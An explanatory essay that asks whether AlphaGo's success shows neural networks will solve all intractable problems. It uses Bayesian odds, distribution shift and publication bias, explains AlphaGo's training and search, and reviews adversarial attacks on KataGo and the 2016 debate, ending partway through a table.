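# Does one neural-network success show that all intractable problems will yield to scale and data?

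## The inference and how to test it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Neural networks drew wide attention in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Many experts had thought such a win was a decade away, and some observers concluded that, with enough data and computing power, networks could do anything else that had so far resisted computers. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's head, draws a narrower lesson in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that the win showed the techniques were ready to start being used on real scientific problems. The broader conclusion generalizes from one case to all cases, and its strength depends on what else could explain AlphaGo's win.

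### Networks, training and scale

The input to a network is a list of numbers. For a Go position, it might be one number for each of the 361 points on the board, recording a black stone, a white stone or an empty point. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple fixed function and feeds the results into another round of the same arithmetic. Each round is called a layer, and the last one produces the output, such as a probability for each legal move. None of this is specific to Go, and the same design can take the brightness values of a photograph and give the probability that it shows a bicycle.

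With random parameters the output is useless, and training is the cure. Training data are, in the simplest case, inputs for which somebody has already supplied the right answer. A loss function puts a penalty on each of the network's answers, and the training procedure nudges every parameter in whichever direction lowers the average penalty:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

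Here f is the network, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, y₁ to yₙ are the right answers and n is the number of examples. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen describes billions of tiny automatic adjustments to a model with millions of parameters, and says the network "gets good for reasons no one really understands". People therefore find out what a network can do mostly by trying it, so it matters a great deal how they interpret each success.

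Scale means the amount of computing power, the size of the model and the quantity of training data. A bigger model can represent more complicated relations between input and answer, more examples rule out more of the wrong relations, and more computing power makes the extra adjustments possible. Together these lower the average loss on cases like those in the training data. Scale does not supply the loss function, which is much easier to specify for some problems than for others. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2018), AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, played chess to maximise its score, with a defeat counted as minus one, a draw as zero and a win as plus one. No one can state a self-driving car's goal so simply, and scaling up a network with a badly chosen goal only makes it better at pursuing that goal.

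### Two meanings of "intractable"

In ordinary use, an intractable problem is one that nobody has managed to solve, and Go was one until 2016. Google's post announcing its Go program, *AlphaGo* (2016), said that the game's search space was more than a googol (10^100) times larger than that of chess and that computers had only played at amateur level. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* called the search through possible moves intractable. Nielsen objects that the number of positions doesn't explain the difficulty. In chess, a programmer can start from the value of the pieces, but decades of work had produced no good way to write down what makes a Go position strong. On his account, Go was intractable relative to the methods people had, and a better method was enough to change that.

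Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, uses "intractable" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts intractable problems with those that an efficient algorithm can solve in practice. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, given the distances between them. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Having many possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard, since a list of twenty names has even more possible orders and is easy to sort. But nobody has found an algorithm that gives the shortest trip for *every* set of cities without the work becoming unmanageable as the number of cities grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

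A program may find excellent routes through the sets of cities that delivery firms actually face without settling whether an efficient algorithm exists for every set, because the theory concerns the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. Go on the standard board comes in only one size. AlphaGo's win therefore settled a question about practice and has no bearing on whether an efficient algorithm exists for every instance of some other problem.

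### When the cases change

Success on a problem also depends on which cases of it turn up. Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) records how often each combination of input and answer occurs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as a difference between this joint distribution in training and in use:

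P_training(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

Their example is a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bicycles in photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. The pictures change while the relation between picture and label stays the same, since a painted chair is still labelled a chair. The relation can also change. For example, a fever and a cough point to a different illness once an epidemic has begun.

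Average loss is calculated only from training examples, so it doesn't penalise errors on other kinds of cases. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that models which do very well on their training data can "fail utterly" in use. It makes the stronger point that when the right answers for the new cases are missing, they can't be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about how the training and new distributions differ. A believer in scale could fairly reply that the training data can be widened to include paintings as well as photographs. That can work, but only if someone has the paintings, and adding more photographs is no substitute. Go is less exposed to this problem because championship matches have the same rules as practice games.

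### Two claims that fit the same win

Many concluded from AlphaGo that neural networks, given enough data and computing power, will solve any problem now thought intractable. This is the *general claim*. The competing *conditional claim* is that they will solve only those hard problems that have certain properties. In both claims, "intractable" means intractable in practice. In the complexity-theory sense, the general claim would mean that there is an efficient method for every instance of a problem, which no number of wins on typical instances could establish.

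Go provides one possible list of the properties. The game has an unambiguous score. It is easy to write a simulator, a program that reproduces the rules well enough to generate unlimited practice. It is also easy to write a verifier, a procedure that checks automatically and reliably whether a proposed answer is right, at least for the question of who won. Matches are also much like practice. Other lists would also be reasonable, and the conditional claim has little content until someone specifies one.

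Nielsen, though enthusiastic about AlphaGo, saw the gap between the two claims at the time. "Intuition" is one word for many mental activities, and a network that captures some of them may be no good at others. He wrote that it was still tempting to reason that computers already had logic, now had intuition, and so must be close to general intelligence.

Since Go has all the properties just listed, the conditional claim predicts a win there just as well as the general claim does. Bayes' rule shows what follows. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

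P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, and P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of success at Go | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
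|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claim | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| Conditional claim | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.776 |
| Networks cannot do this kind of problem | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.58 | 1.000 |

The probability of the general claim rises from 0.10 to about 0.155, so it was reasonable to take the claim more seriously after AlphaGo. However, all of that gain comes from the third hypothesis. The odds of the general claim against the conditional claim were 0.10 to 0.50, or 1 to 5, before the match, and they are 0.155 to 0.776, still 1 to 5, afterwards. In a general form of the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, which here is 0.9/0.9, or one.

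Readers may dispute the priors, and one who starts at 5 to 1 in favour of the general claim will still be at 5 to 1 after the calculation. The general claim may therefore still be probable, but anyone who prefers it to the conditional claim needs grounds other than the win at Go.

A better objection is that the conditional claim predicts the win only in hindsight. Before 2016 few people could have said with confidence that Go had the properties networks need, so perhaps the claim deserved a likelihood of 0.6. With that figure, the odds move from 1:5 to 3:10, which is a real but modest shift. Another success would be unlikely to shift them as much, because once somebody has fixed the list of properties, both views predict success on the next problem that has them all.

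### What would separate the two claims

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they give different likelihoods to some possible outcome. The general and conditional claims give different likelihoods to success or failure on a problem that lacks the properties of Go, such as one with no agreed score, no way to generate practice, or cases in use that differ from those in training.

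Suppose, again for illustration, that success on such a problem has a probability of 0.9 under the general claim and 0.2 under the conditional claim. A success would then multiply the odds on the general claim by 4.5, raising them from 1:5 to nearly even. A failure, with a probability of 0.1 under the general claim and 0.8 under the conditional claim, would lower the odds to 1:40. One such test gives more evidence about the dispute than any number of further board games.

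Defenders of either claim can explain away a result that counts against it. The general claim contains the phrase "given enough data and computing power", so its defenders can blame any failure on too little of either. But they must then assign a lower probability to success at today's scale, which makes either result weaker evidence. After an unexpected success, defenders of the conditional claim can say that the problem had the right properties all along. The test is informative only if people say beforehand how much scale would be enough and which properties count.

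### How the choice of problems biases the record

A long list of successes in different fields may or may not supply the missing evidence, depending on how researchers chose the problems. Researchers have careers to consider and limited budgets, so they tend to pick problems they expect to suit the method. If every problem they try has the favourable properties, each success is equally likely under both claims, so the odds between them don't change. In the illustration above, an endless run of such successes would rule out the third hypothesis but still leave the probability of the general claim at one in six.

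Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, measured something close to this. They used a language model to identify roughly 311,000 papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million in six natural sciences, then mapped papers so that similar topics lay close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, at the median, than batches of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields. A topic's original impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to whether it attracted AI, while the availability of data was a major factor. This is a correlation, and a contraction of under 5% is not dramatic, but its direction matters here because the attempts cluster where data are plentiful, and both claims imply that networks will do well there.

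Reporting adds a second filter. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed work that uses machine learning to speed up solving the equations that describe fluids, a task for which standard numerical methods already exist. Of the 82 articles they found that compared speeds, 76 claimed to beat the standard method and only 4 reported doing worse. But 60 of those 76 used a weak baseline, such as a slow, highly accurate solver that would have run much faster at the network's lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the results against stronger standard methods, and the standard method performed better in seven.

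That rate comes from one area of physics and may be better elsewhere. Where it holds, a published success is likely even if networks have no advantage. Raising the likelihood for the third hypothesis in the table from 0.1 to 0.6 to reflect this increases the probability of the general claim only from 0.10 to about 0.115. This doubt doesn't apply to AlphaGo's win, which came in a public match against a human opponent of known strength, but it does apply to much of the other evidence that people cite alongside it.

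Liu and colleagues use "selection bias" to mean choosing training data in a way that misrepresents the population of interest. People who generalise from famous successes have the same problem as the classifier trained only on photographs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe the resulting error as confusing progress in one task, such as classifying images, with progress in another, such as predicting social outcomes. They propose studying how well machine learning works on tasks across scientific fields to find the limits to prediction. That means attempting problems that suit the method badly and publishing the failures.

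## How AlphaGo won at Go, and what its method needed

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a conventional search program, and the combination relied on features of Go that many other problems lack. Knowing these features helps identify problems that suit neural networks badly. Later programs did not need some of them. Later opponents found a weakness in the unlimited practice that had seemed to be the method's greatest strength.

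### Why Go resisted computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures enemy stones by completely surrounding them. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent.

In principle a computer could play such a game perfectly by looking ahead to every possible ending. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, define the value of a position s under perfect play as follows:

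v*(s) = +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, if the game has ended at s

v*(s) = the largest value of −v*(f(s, a)) over all legal moves a, otherwise

Here f(s, a) is the position that move a leads to. The minus sign reflects that a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. The definition is exact, but nobody can carry out the calculation, because with b legal moves per position and games of d moves, there are roughly b^d sequences to examine. Silver and colleagues put b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which gives more than 10¹²³ sequences. For Go they put b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives about 10³⁶⁰.

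Full look-ahead is infeasible in chess too. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position with a formula. Nielsen pointed out that nobody had a good formula for Go. Strong players talk about "light" and "heavy" shapes and about *aji*, the latent possibilities of a group of stones, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Such ideas are hard to turn into arithmetic. The best programs before AlphaGo instead used rollouts, in which they finished the game many times with quick, partly random moves and averaged the results. This method got them to strong amateur level.

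A program can therefore save work by considering fewer moves at each position, or by judging positions without playing on to the end. AlphaGo used a different kind of network for each.

### Learning to choose moves

The policy network takes a position s and gives a probability p(a | s) for each legal move a. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. Each training step adjusted the network's parameters, σ, in proportion to

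∂ log p_σ(a | s) / ∂σ

where a is the move that the human played. This is the direction of change that most increases the probability of that move. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. Hand-prepared inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group, contributed little, since accuracy was still 55.7% without them.

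A move that people often play isn't necessarily one that wins. In the second stage, a copy of the network with parameters ρ played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and the training procedure adjusted ρ in proportion to

(∂ log p_ρ(a_t | s_t) / ∂ρ) × z_t

Here s_t is the position at turn t, a_t is the move the network made there, and z_t is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. After a win, the update makes all of the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. One game is therefore weak evidence about any particular move, and the method works only because, over many games, good moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do. DeepMind ran 1.28 million games in a day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do a network's arithmetic quickly.

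The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, using no look-ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

### Learning to judge positions

The value network, v_θ(s), estimates the result of the game from position s. Training reduces the squared error (z − v_θ(s))², where z is the actual result and θ are the network's parameters. DeepMind first trained the network on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

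DeepMind then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the errors were 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. This small gap indicates that the human games had provided too few independent results, only 160,000 across millions of positions. Nobody could have collected 30 million more games from strong players, but a simulator could generate that many.

### Searching with the networks

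During a game, AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each position s already in the tree, a simulation follows the move a that has the largest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the simulations that played move a from position s.
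- u(s, a) is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little examination.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gave to the move.
- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total over all legal moves b.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. DeepMind used 5.

As an invented example, suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has P = 0.5, N = 80 and Q = 0.10, while move B has P = 0.1, N = 4 and Q = 0.05. The bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.31, for A and 5 × 0.1 × 10/5, or 1.0, for B. The totals are 0.41 and 1.05, so between these two the next simulation tries B, even though A has the better average and the policy network gave it a higher probability. B's bonus shrinks as its N grows, so if its average stays low, the search goes back to A.

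When a simulation reaches a position s_L at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it as

V(s_L) = (1 − λ) × v_θ(s_L) + λ × z_L

where z_L is the result of one fast rollout to the end of the game and λ, set to 0.5, gives the two estimates equal weight. This value then updates the averages and counts of every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

The search contributed a great deal to AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind compared versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning. The full single-machine program scored 2,890. The imitation network playing alone scored 1,517, below the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs. The program scored 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without rollouts. Saying that a neural network beat the professionals is therefore a bit misleading, because the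 networks needed a search that could compute the exact consequences of every move it considered.

Human games also remained useful, because the search worked better with the network trained to imitate human moves than with the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while training on game results concentrates on the single best one.

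### The matches and the machines

The single-machine version of AlphaGo ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A distributed version with more than twenty times the hardware (1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs) won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a clear improvement but a modest one for that much extra hardware.

The distributed version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0. Fan won two of five faster informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count. According to Scientific American, Fan was outside the world's top 300, and Lee Sedol, who was among the top handful, studied Fan's games and expected to win 5–0 or at worst 4–1. Lee lost 4–1 to a much-improved version in Seoul in March 2016. A University of Alberta timeline lists a 3–0 win for AlphaGo over Ke Jie in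 2017.

AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee contradicted centuries of accepted wisdom about where to place a stone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats it as evidence that training on rewards can produce new knowledge as well as more efficient versions of known play. That seems right about Go, where the score shows whether a strange move helped to win.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without using human games. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. A single network produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and the search used these to produce better move probabilities. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's probabilities and predict each game's winner. Each round of training made the next round of search stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version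 that had defeated Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero dropped the Go-specific parts of the design, so that the same procedure could learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat AlphaGo Zero at Go and the leading specialised programs at the other two games.

These results are good evidence against the idea that networks can only rearrange what people already know. DeepMind made the stronger claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, because the programmers had supplied the rules, the structure of the board and the tree search. They had also chosen convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns everywhere on the board, and used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. Marcus suspects that DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing system, which had no built-in rules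 or tree search, would have failed at Go, but he gives no experiment to support this.

DeepMind's later program MuZero weakens part of the objection, because it planned with a model of the game that it had learned itself. But it still played its training games in an exact simulator that enforced the rules and determined the winner. Chelsea Finn, then a robotics researcher at Berkeley, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Removing the human games made the simulator more important, since it now had to supply all the data.

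### Which properties of Go mattered

| Property of Go | How AlphaGo's method used it |
|---|---|
| Deterministic: a move always has the same effect | The search computed future positions exactly |
| Fully observed: both players see the whole board | The networks never had to guess at hidden facts |
| Discrete: there are at most 361 points to play on | The policy network gave every move a probability, and the search counted visits to each |
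| Cheap to simulate: about 1,000 rollouts a second on one processor thread | Self-play supplied tens of millions of games |
| Easy to score: the rules determine the winner | Every game came with a correct result and needed no human judge |

The method used all five, but that doesn't make all five necessary. StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, hides most of the map from each player and can require thousands of quick actions. In 2018, Quanta Magazine reported that no program yet matched the top players. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, though it first learned from human games and then trained against a league of varied opponents.

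More recent work needed less computation. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a smaller real-time strategy game that also has hidden information. The program trained for seven days on four GPUs, then beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the game's public ladder. The team released a simulator that produces over 40 million frames per second on a single GPU.

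So "fully observed" should probably come off the list. Anyone who had stated the conditional claim with all five properties would have predicted failure at these games, so the successes should count somewhat against that version. But StarCraft and Generals.io still have a fast, exact simulator and an undisputed winner. Practically every game has both, so we can't learn from games whether networks would succeed without them.

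### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo is a free Go program from 2019 that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and its later versions are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program could beat KataGo without playing Go well.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not read the network's parameters. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

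The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple hand-written restriction on passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the restricted program, which found a weakness in how KataGo judged the board. KataGo would form a large ring-shaped group of stones and leave it undefended until the adversary could capture all of it. For most of these games, KataGo's network put its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

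The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well beyond human strength. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it probably found a weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go. The weakness wasn't unique to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A team member who is a strong Go player learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving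 the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would hardly ever lose.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the self-play games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

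Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional layers were to blame, because they gradually combine information from small neighbourhoods and might misjudge large groups.

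| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, version of December 2023 | 91% (a new trick without a ring) | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
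| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a hybrid of the two designs as a defence. Tseng and colleagues report that it resisted a set of ring positions better than a conventional network but was still vulnerable. They think self-play itself is the most likely remaining cause.

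The defences generally made the programs harder to beat. The attacker that won 81% of its games in the table won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that doesn't change takes little computing power, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in the nine-round experiment.

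### Distribution shift inside a single game

Distribution shift can occur in Go even though a match has the same rules as practice, because the rules only determine which positions are possible. How often each position occurs depends on the players. KataGo was trained on positions from games against itself, where a ring like the adversary's hardly ever arises, but in use an opponent can steer towards one every time.

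The average loss barely reflects this problem, even though the mistake decides nearly every game against the adversary. Suppose one training position in 100,000 contains such a ring, and the network is completely wrong about it, estimating +1 when the true value is −1. The squared error is 4, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.00004 to the average. The average error of AlphaGo's value network was 0.234.

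Self-play also supplies the answers the program learns from, and these may be wrong for the same reason. If neither copy of the program detects that a ring of stones can be captured, the group survives, its owner wins, and the recorded result reinforces the mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that practice against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo was evidently still some way from that ideal after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training.

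The defences above were attempts to widen the training data, as a believer in scale would suggest, in a game where producing more data requires only computing time. Each worked mainly on the kinds of ring it had covered, whereas people hardly notice the differences between these kinds and can handle them all easily. More training might still solve the problem, but nobody has yet shown how much would be enough.

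Other self-play programs have similar weaknesses, though the evidence is less striking. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests learning agents in small games, mostly simplified poker, against an adversary that can remove some of their options. In one family of poker games, the advantage of well-chosen removals over random ones rose from 2.2 times to 4.8 times as the game grew from 50 states to 5,531, and further training didn't help the agents recover. These games are tiny, and an opponent at Go can't forbid moves, so I wouldn't infer much about KataGo from these results.

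Like the Generals.io program, KataGo had an impressive record against people. Enthusiasts and professionals played against it and studied with it for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its ring weakness until they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

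## What was concluded from AlphaGo, and the replies

Most of the argument over what AlphaGo showed took place in the first months of 2016, before AlphaGo Zero and long before anyone trained a program to beat KataGo. Some people drew cautious conclusions, and others came close to claiming that all intractable problems would yield to scale and data. Critics replied within weeks, and a decade of later results makes it possible to check many of their replies.

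### What people concluded

Silver and colleagues ended their paper with the hope that programs could now match people in other "seemingly intractable" areas of AI. As a precedent, they noted that Monte Carlo tree search, the previous big advance in computer Go, had also led to progress in planning, scheduling and constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet many conditions at once). Their hope for "other" areas need not cover all of them, and the precedent is narrower still, because tree search helps only where a program can work out or simulate the results of its choices.

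Bolder conclusions soon appeared, including a claim on the technology site Slashdot that "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI". The machine-learning researcher John Langford quoted it in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, where he complained of "giddy overstatement".

On the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained. He didn't consider robotic cars such a sign, or Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He argued that human intelligence might not be very complicated, and that "current algorithms are touching on keystone, foundational aspects of it", though he didn't think deep learning in particular would lead all the way to human-level AI. People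 play Go by intuition, which he took to mean that the brain's general way of learning happens to work well on the game. If a network could do something similar, it might be starting to generalise as the brain does.

In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that same month, one commenter concluded that AI could now learn to outdo people at any human task, given "a sufficient source of training data". This is nearly the general claim. When someone objected, the commenter admitted using the word "sufficient" as cover, because nobody knew how much data a given task would need, but still held that a machine could do even physics research if somebody could generate the training data. Generating that data is much of the difficulty, because for unknown physics it means running the experiments.

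### The argument from the cortex

Another commenter in the thread expected wide success because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking. Artificial networks were already good at vision, and now they were good at Go, a very different task. The commenter wrote, "Going from superhuman vision to superhuman Go suggests superhuman anything/everything is getting near."

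A critic replied that a laptop runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuits, and that we can infer little from this about how similar the two programs are. The first commenter welcomed the analogy, saying the important discovery was that the cortex is general-purpose rather than wired separately for each task. Both points seem right. If one kind of circuit can do everything, a suitable network for each task probably exists, but training still has to find it. The critic added that the set of all possible computer programs also contains a solution to every solvable problem, but nobody finds those solutions by trying programs at random. Training a network works far better than random search on some problems, but in 2016 nobody could say how many.

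Critics also said that networks need far more examples than people do. The defender of the cortex argument estimated that a top professional takes in between 100,000 and 1 million games by playing, watching and reading, while AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games. Someone objected that 100,000 games in ten years seemed too many, since it means 27 a day, and others replied that future professionals often study Go full-time from childhood. However, the comparison leaves out the roughly 31 million self-play games behind AlphaGo's final networks, which bring its experience to about 30 to 300 times the professional's. That didn't matter much in Go, where games are easy to generate, but it would matter for tasks where examples are hard to obtain.

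### Whether the argument proves too much

One critic in the thread said that Yudkowsky's argument proves too much, because it would have worked equally well for checkers or chess. When programs beat the best players at those games, people could have said that searching through possibilities was the foundation of intelligence, and that Go players surely use the same brain as chess players. Programs won at checkers in 1994 and at chess in 1997, according to Google's announcement, but neither win brought general intelligence. The critic also noted that tree search had taken Go programs to a strong amateur level. The programs had stayed well behind professionals, even though professionals and amateurs have the same kind of brain.

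A defender replied that Yudkowsky's case rested on AlphaGo's methods, and that a win by itself would not have impressed him. Nielsen drew a similar contrast, writing that Deep Blue's technology was useful for little beyond chess. This answers the chess example well, but it works less well for tree search, which spread to several other fields and still came nowhere near general intelligence. A method can therefore be quite general and still have limits. Later events have still weakened the objection, since neural networks have spread to protein structure and language, which Deep Blue's methods never did.

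Another participant asked whether failure at Go, despite a lot of effort, would have been evidence that human-level AI was far away. If so, success has to be evidence in the other direction. This follows from the fact that a prior is an average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In the earlier made-up example of Bayes' rule, AlphaGo's success raised the probability of the general claim from 0.10 to 0.155. A failure would have lowered it to about 0.024. Weighted by the probabilities of success (0.58) and failure (0.42), these two results average to the original 0.10. So anyone who would have lowered their estimate after a failure can't dismiss the success entirely. But how much they should raise it depends on how strongly they expected the success. Irpan (2016), who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo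 tree search, found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising", and someone in that position should have changed their mind only a little.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, complained more generally that researchers treated every improvement in a program as a step along a continuous path to human intelligence, when nobody had shown that the path went that far. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. The monkey would gain height, but only up to the top of the tree.

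Bar-Hillel's example of a barrier was the sentence "The box was in the pen". Translating it correctly requires knowing that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. In 1960 he argued that the successes of early translation programs gave no reason to expect machines to have such knowledge. Language models now routinely handle sentences like this, so he was wrong about the barrier. But he was right that the early programs were not a first step towards overcoming it, because modern systems were not developed from their dictionaries and hand-written rules.

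The same caution still applies to AlphaGo. Better play shows progress at Go, but it takes a further reason to think that the same approach will work in medicine or physics. But calling an argument a first-step fallacy doesn't show that progress will stop. Critics need to say where they expect it to stop, and some of AlphaGo's critics did.

### Data that go out of date

A critic of the "any task" claim objected that it assumes a stable world. Someone who wants to model the economy of the United States can't simply use figures from the 1950s, because the economy has changed in complicated ways since then. The speed at which data go stale limits how much relevant data can ever exist, and this in turn limits how complicated a model anyone can fit. As a simple version, suppose r examples arrive each year and stay relevant for T years. Then the number of useful examples, n, satisfies

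n ≤ r × T

A monthly statistic whose causes stay the same for 20 years gives 240 examples, and more computing power doesn't add any. AlphaGo's value network also had too few examples until self-play supplied more games.

A believer in scale could reply that the model should train on many countries and periods, so that it learns how economies change. This would help if some of the underlying patterns carry over from one country or decade to another. The objection still holds where nobody knows which patterns carry over.

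### Abilities that AlphaGo's methods lacked

Several critics named specific things that AlphaGo's methods could not do. Langford noted that random playouts had long been unusually effective in Go, and he doubted that the program's approach would carry over to board games where they work less well. He also pointed to exploration, the problem of finding good strategies that a learner has never tried. DeepMind's Atari player did badly on about a quarter of its games, and Langford suspected that this was because it explored only by making small random changes to its usual behaviour. If a reward requires one exact sequence of 20 actions, with four choices each time, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts. Much more efficient methods existed, but they relied on a table with an entry for each situation, which is impractical when there are too many to list.

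Commenters on LessWrong also raised hidden information, the lack of training data for proving theorems, and "one-shot" learning, in which a person draws an important general lesson from a single example. The research group AI Impacts keeps a list of AI capabilities that covers the first two results below.

| What critics said was missing | What came later |
|---|---|
| Success at board games less suited to random playouts | AlphaZero beat the best chess and shogi players after less than eight hours' training on each game |
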